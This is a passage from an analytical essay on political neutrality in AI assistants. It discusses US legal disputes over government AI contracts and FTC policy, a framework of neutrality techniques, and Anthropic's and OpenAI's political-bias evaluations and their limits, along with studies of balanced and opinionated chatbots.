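The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to control speech, and two lines of Supreme Court cases support different conclusions about how it applies to government funding. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the court held that the government may choose which services it pays for, so it could fund family planning while refusing to fund abortion counselling. But in a 2013 case, the court ruled that the government could not require organisations to adopt a policy against prostitution in order to receive money to fight HIV and AIDS, because it may not use its spending to control what its partners say outside the programme it funds.

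Rozenshtein thinks the order is probably constitutional, because it sets specifications for a product and applies only to models the government buys. The best counter-argument is that developers can't afford to build separate models for the government and the public, so the rule would also change what the public reads. Rozenshtein considers this argument weak for two reasons. The order targets intentional choices, which developers mostly make late in training, when separate versions are easier to produce. Vendors can also comply through disclosure alone.

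The second reason depends on the contract's exact wording. GSA's early draft left out the exception for visible judgments, so a vendor could not have relied on it in the same way. The October clause avoids much of this problem by dropping most of the neutrality language.

The Brennan Center worries more about threats than about the text. If a chatbot's answer offends the administration and spreads online, officials could threaten to withhold contracts until the company changes its model. This worry became more concrete in August 2026, when a judge found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). That dispute was not about "woke AI", and in September an appeals court upheld a parallel measure against the company under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer,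 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). But a developer who watched the dispute may hesitate to defend an answer that officials dislike.

### Neutrality beyond government contracts

The government has also proposed to regulate the answers that the public receives. In July 2026 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, published a draft policy statement on accuracy in AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the agency would use its power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" against companies that distort answers to serve undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones.

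The idea overlaps with the autonomy argument against hidden slant, but regulators would have to decide what counts as an undistorted answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) argues that this would make the agency "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate" and violate the First Amendment. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that deception normally requires a claim, omission or promise that would mislead reasonable consumers, and it doubts that the big providers' statements give the agency a case. By that reasoning, companies that promise objectivity take on more legal risk than companies that advertise a slant.

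The draft also aims to override some state laws. The FTC's example is Colorado's AI law, which the state has since replaced. The agency said the law appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output to advance the state's ideology. Tech Policy Press points out that the original law required measures against discrimination by algorithms and did not expressly require ideological bias. The Cato Institute shares the FTC's concern that such state laws restrict free speech, but has reservations about the agency's authority to intervene and the scope of its plan.

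The FTC and Colorado disagree about the neutral point. The FTC treats a model's unaltered output as the truthful baseline and Colorado's safeguards as a distortion, whereas Colorado treated the safeguards as a correction to discriminatory output. A model's raw output is no more neutral than the text it learned from, so leaving it alone isn't necessarily impartial. Corrections don't always make a model fairer either, as the pictures of the Founding Fathers showed.

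One test of any such rule is whether its supporters would accept it from their opponents. A later administration could use GSA's clause to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", decide that this includes praise for traditional marriage or gun ownership, and suspend the models that offer it. Conservatives would then want to see the test questions, which gives them a good reason to support publishing the questions now.

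## Working definitions of an impartial answer and how well they perform

American officials have asked for neutral models without agreeing on what a neutral answer looks like. Developers need a definition to decide what to train a model towards and how to check the result. Fisher and colleagues propose a broad set of eight techniques for approximating neutrality, while Anthropic and OpenAI have each turned a narrower definition into a test that produces a score.

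### Eight approximations of neutrality

Four of the techniques apply to a single answer, three to an assistant as a whole, and one to all the assistants on the market. In the formal conditions, *M*(*x*) is the assistant's answer to question *x*.

| Technique | Formal condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | *M*(*x*) = ∅ | The assistant gives no answer. |
| Avoidance | dist(*M*(*x*), {*y*\*}) > *k* | The reply differs in meaning from a direct answer, *y*\*, by more than a chosen amount. |
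| Reasonable pluralism | *M*(*x*) = {*y*₁, ..., *y*ₘ} | The answer contains all *m* reasonable views. |
| Output transparency | *M*(*x*) = {*y*ᵢ, *b*(*i*)} | The answer may lean, but it comes with a description of its lean. |
| Uniform neutrality | *M*(*x* given K) ≈ *M*(*x* given L) | Everyone gets about the same answer. |
| Reflective neutrality | User *U*ⱼ gets *M*ⱼ | Each user gets a version that shares their bias. |
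| System transparency | *M*ᵢ comes with *B*(*i*) | The developer describes the assistant's overall bias. |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var({*M*ᵢ(*x*)}) > *k* | Different assistants give sufficiently different answers. |

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on whether it is useful, safe, clear, fair to all viewpoints and respectful of users' control over what they read. Uniform neutrality comes closest to passing on all five, failing only on user control. Every technique passes on either safety or user control, but not both. This is partly because they count exposure to biased content as a possible harm, so a technique that lets people read whatever they choose will usually fail on safety.

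### One question, four answers

The four techniques for single answers are easiest to compare on one question, such as "Should our country cut immigration?"

| Technique | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with political questions." |
| Avoidance | "Governments control immigration through visas, quotas and asylum rules." |
| Reasonable pluralism | "People who favour a cut argue that it would ease pressure on housing and that a government should put its own citizens first. People who oppose one argue that employers need the workers and that refugees have a strong claim to help. Others would keep the total but change who gets in. The effects on rents and wages vary by place and type of worker, and the rest depends on what you value." |
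| Output transparency | "Yes, because fewer arrivals would ease demand for housing. This answer argues for one side. It leaves out the taxes immigrants pay and the jobs that might go unfilled." |

A refusal leaves users in whatever information bubble they already have, without feeding it, and they may take the question to a source they find more agreeable. Avoidance has the same weakness. Its formal condition is also too loose, because it only requires distance from a direct answer. An unrelated reply, such as a recipe, would meet it, and so would a remark about crowded schools that doesn't answer the question but still leans towards a cut.

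Presenting all reasonable views is the best of the four for someone in what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble, because it supplies the arguments they haven't heard. It does less for people in an echo chamber. The formal condition also ignores order and proportion because it treats an answer as a set of views, so ten paragraphs for cutting immigration and half a sentence against would satisfy it. Fisher and colleagues add that long lists of views can overload readers.

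A label can weaken an epistemic bubble if it names the missing arguments, as the one in the table does. In an echo chamber, a bare label such as "this answer leans right" might give readers a reason to stop reading. Reliable labels are also hard to produce. A model could check its own answer for bias, but Fisher and colleagues warn that this might amplify the bias. They also knew of no classifier built to detect political slant.

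### Techniques for whole assistants

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer can't slant its answers to match each user's views, so it avoids the filter bubble that an agreeable assistant would create. But if the shared answer is slanted, it puts all users in the same epistemic bubble.

Fisher and colleagues also apply uniform neutrality to topics. For example, an assistant should express similar sentiments when asked how it feels about Donald Trump and about Barack Obama. This is a reasonable rule for expressions of warmth but a bad one for factual claims. If a court has convicted one senator of taking bribes and not another, accurate accounts of the two will differ in tone.

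Reflective neutrality, in which the assistant matches the user's bias, produces a filter bubble by design. The name comes from therapy, where a therapist repeats a patient's thought to stay neutral and help the patient understand it. The comparison is weak because a therapist who says "You feel that immigration is out of control" adds no evidence, whereas an assistant that shares the user's bias will usually supply some. In the experiments on sycophancy, one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, but validation alone did not.

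Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" to disclose a system's bias. It would show where an assistant stands on several scales, such as economic policy, social policy and attitudes to the establishment. It would also describe the training data and the people who built and tested the model, with separate versions for different countries and languages. This is more informative than a single left–right score. But a government designing the label might favour questions such as how far the model supports the current leader. Independent groups would be less tempted, but they have little money and no power to make companies cooperate.

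A label like this could weaken or strengthen bubbles. Some users would use it to find an assistant that challenges their views, and others to find one that agrees with them, as most liberals and most conservatives did when He and colleagues let them choose.

The effect of offering assistants with different political leanings depends on how people use them. People who compare several will hear more arguments, while people who settle on one they like may hear fewer than they would from a single balanced product. Fisher and colleagues point out that users also need to be told which way each assistant leans, since they can't choose a range of views without knowing this.

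### Choosing between the techniques

No single technique works well for every question, so Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree that starts with whether the user wants information or an opinion. "Where can I vote?" needs only a direct answer, and so does "Should we have slavery?", because there is little or no debate about it. On gun control, an assistant can present the few common positions. "Who is the best president?" has too many defensible answers for a balanced overview, so the assistant should give partial information or avoid the question.

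The tree works less well for disputed facts. One of its questions is whether the facts are "contested or debated", and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the question of whether humans cause climate change is hard to classify. People do debate it, so a developer who went by the amount of debate would produce false balance.

The tree also distinguishes good faith from bad faith. Someone who asks for the arguments for and against a conspiracy theory gets an answer, while someone who asks how much longer "they" can keep it secret gets a refusal. This seems like a mistake, because a sincere believer might well ask the second question, and a refusal would fit what an echo chamber had taught them about censorship. A polite answer that explained the evidence would have a better chance of helping.

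Fisher and colleagues tested their framework on models that are now several generations old. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of contested political questions, whereas R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side on about 21%. The researchers thought that questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights deserved a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on them 69% of the time. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and a check by two people on a small sample found only 75% agreement, so small differences between the models mean little.

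### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's definition of even-handedness requires equal depth, engagement and quality for opposing viewpoints, whereas the formal condition for reasonable pluralism sets no standard for how much space or effort each view should get. Anthropic also wants Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.

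The company's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The two requests in each pair are for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as a case for the Democrats' health care policies and a case for the Republicans'. The requests cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes, assessments of evidence and questions about what the model would support.

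Another model grades the answers on three measures:

- Even-handedness: whether both requests get similarly detailed and well-supported help. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance through caveats and counterarguments.
- Refusals: whether the assistant declines to help.

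Anthropic published results for six models in November 2025.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is hard to interpret because Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic used other developers' prompts where they were public, and acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. Gemini's score is more impressive because it came first without a system prompt.

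Scores for opposing perspectives were much lower. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers, the highest share of any model, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Grok 4. A low score isn't necessarily a fault, because many of the tasks ask for a one-sided essay or argument. But an assistant can score about 95% for even-handedness and still leave the other side out of most of its answers, so people who ask only for their own side's case can stay in their bubbles.

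Anthropic doesn't seem to be trying to break people out of their information bubbles. One of the character traits it has used to train Claude includes the words "it’s not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives".

Later Claude models have scored about the same or higher. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that without a system prompt, even-handedness rose from 94.9% for Mythos 5 to 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.) Even-handedness improved because Mythos 5.1 responded more fairly to requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user of something.

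If the score is the share of pairs that pass, Mythos 5 failed about 69 of the 1,350 pairs and Mythos 5.1 about 23. That is progress on this test, but it leaves the test little room to distinguish good models from better ones. The scores also don't settle whether Claude leans politically, which outside tests such as The Washington Post's measure more directly.

### Can models grade models?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers in the 2025 test, including its own. To check the results, Anthropic had two other models grade some of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5 agreed 94% of the time with Claude Opus 4.1 and 92% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

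These percentages make the grading look more reliable than it is, because most pairs passed. The six models' average score was about 90%. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would both pass a pair 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of pairs. Agreement of 92% is clearly better than that, but it leaves plenty of disagreement about the pairs that might fail, which matter most.

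Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave each model. For even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5's scores had a correlation above 0.99 with Opus 4.1's and 0.86 with GPT-5's. For opposing perspectives, the correlation with GPT-5 was 0.76. Correlations across so few models are unreliable, especially when one of them, Llama 4, scored far below the rest.

The graders also differed most on Llama 4. In an appendix on 250 prompts that GPT-5 graded, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed, and that it passed some pairs in which one side got better arguments and evidence. Claude graded both kinds of pair as failures. Claude's standard seems closer to what most people mean by equal help, but the disagreement shows that Llama 4's 66% partly reflects how strict the grader was.

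Even perfect agreement between model graders would not prove them right. Most leading models lean left on American questions, so two of them could both fail to detect a weak version of a conservative argument. Human graders miss things too, but a developer can recruit them from both parties and compare their ratings. The low human agreement may even be useful information, because if Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether a pair is fair, a model's consistent verdict would hide that disagreement.

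Outside reviewers could help with this. In April, Anthropic said it was working with three organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation and a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle free expression and political conversations. It has also published its test questions and grading instructions, so critics can rerun the test with their own grader.

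### OpenAI's five axes of bias

OpenAI tests how a model behaves when the user's question is slanted. Its 2025 test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins, "Our country is being invaded, and we’re losing control." The charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization".

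A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five axes of bias that OpenAI defines:

- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint in ways that go beyond correcting facts, such as putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: echoing and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
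- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one legitimate view over others when the user hasn't asked for one side.
- Political refusals: declining a political question without a good reason.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, correctly objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and instead measures a set of behaviours. But a list of behaviours may be more useful than a definition, because people who can't agree on where the political centre lies may still agree that a chatbot shouldn't inflame an angry user.

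The escalation axis also covers something that Anthropic's measure of even-handedness misses. An assistant that enthusiastically agrees with everyone might tell one user that immigration is ruining the country and another that only racists would limit it. If the two answers were equally detailed and well argued, the assistant could get full marks for even-handedness, but it would do terribly on OpenAI's test.

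OpenAI found little or no bias in its models' answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias in answers to charged ones. Bias usually took the form of personal opinions, asymmetric coverage or escalation. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones, which may reflect the fixed left lean that outside researchers have measured. The company's researchers told Axios that there was still room for improvement (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025).

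The overall scores are harder to interpret. The worst results for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so readers can't easily tell how much of a score of 0.1 comes from bias and how much from strict grading. The overall score also measures the amount of bias, not its direction. A model that leaned left half the time and right half the time could get the same score as one that always leaned left.

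OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. Most of that traffic is not about politics, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers. In Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude, 0.5% concerned elections. If the same share applied to ChatGPT responses and all the biased ones were about elections, up to 2% of election answers could be biased and the overall figure would still be 0.01%.

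OpenAI also left web search out of its test, so an assistant that cited a disguised campaign website in balanced language would pass.

On its page about safeguards for the 2026 elections, updated in October, OpenAI refers to the 2025 test and calls itself "a leader in political bias evaluations", but gives no new scores.

### What a high score leaves out

An assistant can help both sides equally and still favor one. For example, it could write equally good speeches for and against cutting immigration, then recommend a cut whenever someone asked for its view. Anthropic's test includes opinion questions, but they make up only part of the score. If they were one of nine equally common types of task, an assistant that failed every opinion question and handled all other requests perfectly would still score 89%.

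A milder lean, such as the one that *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* found in GPT-5.5, could lower the score even less. A developer therefore needs to measure an assistant's political position as well as its even-handedness.

The test could also penalise accuracy. Some of the paired requests ask what research supports a position, and the grader checks whether the evidence given for each side is similarly strong. When the evidence is stronger on one side, an accurate assistant should give unequal answers. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that focused on facts appeared biased because the facts favoured one side. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but none of the three measures in this test scores it. A developer who pushed the even-handedness score to 100% might train the model to exaggerate weak evidence.

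Another objection is that neatly paired requests don't resemble real questions. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes the tasks as common ways in which users might ask Claude for help, and people do ask for essays and arguments. But the score weights every pair equally, so a funny story counts as much as an assessment of the evidence, and an obscure topic as much as a leading election issue. Real questions are also messier, and a loaded one, like some in the study by Xue and colleagues, may have no obvious mirror image. OpenAI's charged questions are closer to real ones, though its staff wrote those too.

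Anthropic's 2025 test also used only single short requests, each with a single answer. This excluded most of the ways an assistant learns a user's politics, including earlier messages and stored memories. An assistant could pass the test and still drift towards the user's politics over 20 messages. A developer could check for this without much difficulty by running the same 1,350 pairs after a conversation in which the user sounded like a Republican, then again after one in which the user sounded like a Democrat, and comparing the answers.

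Anthropic acknowledges several of these limits and adds that the score depends on how many kinds of imbalance the grader checks for. Models would rarely pass if both answers had to use a word like "although" within their first ten words, but nearly all would pass if the answers only had to be about the same length. A score of 95% therefore means that an assistant usually met a particular standard, not that it is 95% neutral.

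### Does balance loosen opinions?

A balanced answer can be fair without changing anyone's mind. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a balanced chatbot with ones that always agreed or always disagreed with the user. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection, then had each student discuss it with a chatbot for five to ten rounds. In each round, the balanced chatbot gave one argument for the student's position and one against it.

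| Chatbot | Students | Changed their stance | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 31% | 5.49 |
| Agreeing | 27 | 33% | 5.17 |
| Opposing | 27 | 59% | 4.56 |

Almost a third of the students changed their stance after talking to a balanced chatbot, but just as many did after talking to one that agreed with everything they said. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, and some students would probably have moved after thinking about the subject on their own for five minutes. The study had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether balance had any effect.

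The evidence for the opposing chatbot is better but still weak. The 59% and 31% figures represent 16 of 27 students and nine of 29, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That passes the usual test of significance, but not the stricter one researchers often use when making three comparisons. The difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots narrowly failed even the usual test.

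The opposing chatbot always disagreed, so it switched sides when the student did. One student found it unreliable because it had adopted her opinion when she questioned it. This may have contributed to its low trust score. If people avoid a chatbot they distrust, its greater ability to change minds won't matter much outside an experiment.

After talking to the chatbot, each student discussed the same question with a person who was secretly working for the researchers and had been told to disagree. Students expressed agreement with this person in 49% of exchanges if their chatbot had agreed with them, 39% if it had been balanced and 31% if it had opposed them. An agreeable assistant might therefore make people more pleasant to those who disagree with them, the opposite of what one would expect from the echo chamber theory. The finding needs to be replicated because the analysis treated several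 exchanges with the same student as independent.

Song and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and chose a subject that few people build their identity around, so their results may not apply to abortion or immigration. Changing people's minds is also a doubtful measure of success, because someone who has good reasons for an opinion should keep it after reading a balanced answer. The number-puzzle experiment suggested that arguing with everyone may not be the best way to correct their mistakes either.

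### Chatbots that defy partisan expectations

People may also become less hostile to the other side without changing their opinions. Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with chatbots that posed as Democrats or Republicans. They expected the most benefit when the chatbot broke a stereotype, either as an opponent who agreed with the participant or as an ally who disagreed.

Conversations with an opponent who agreed with the participant worked best. Compared with people who talked to an ally who agreed, these participants felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. They also saw the gap between the parties on their chosen issue as 9.6 points smaller, from a starting gap of 49.5. Talking to an ally who disagreed also narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties, but mainly because participants felt colder towards their own side. Statistically, this counts as less polarisation,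 though few people would call it an improvement.

Neither conversation measurably changed participants' positions on the issue. The only effect that lasted until the follow-up survey was that people whose ally had disagreed with them saw themselves as further from their own party.

Participants also liked these conversations less. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.28 points lower with an opponent who agreed with them than with an ally who did, and 0.80 points lower with an ally who disagreed. The drop with an agreeing opponent was small, but people were noticeably less willing to have another political discussion with members of that party. If a company offered such conversations as an option, few people might choose them.

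An ordinary assistant would give up some of its impartiality by using this method, since it would have to pose as a member of a party. It might also mislead people, because a Republican who agrees with a Democrat about gun control may not be typical. But an assistant could give the same information honestly. If a Democrat asked what Republicans think about background checks for gun buyers, it could report how many Republicans support them in recent polls, along with the reasons others give for opposing them. Nobody seems to have tested whether such an answer would have the same effect.
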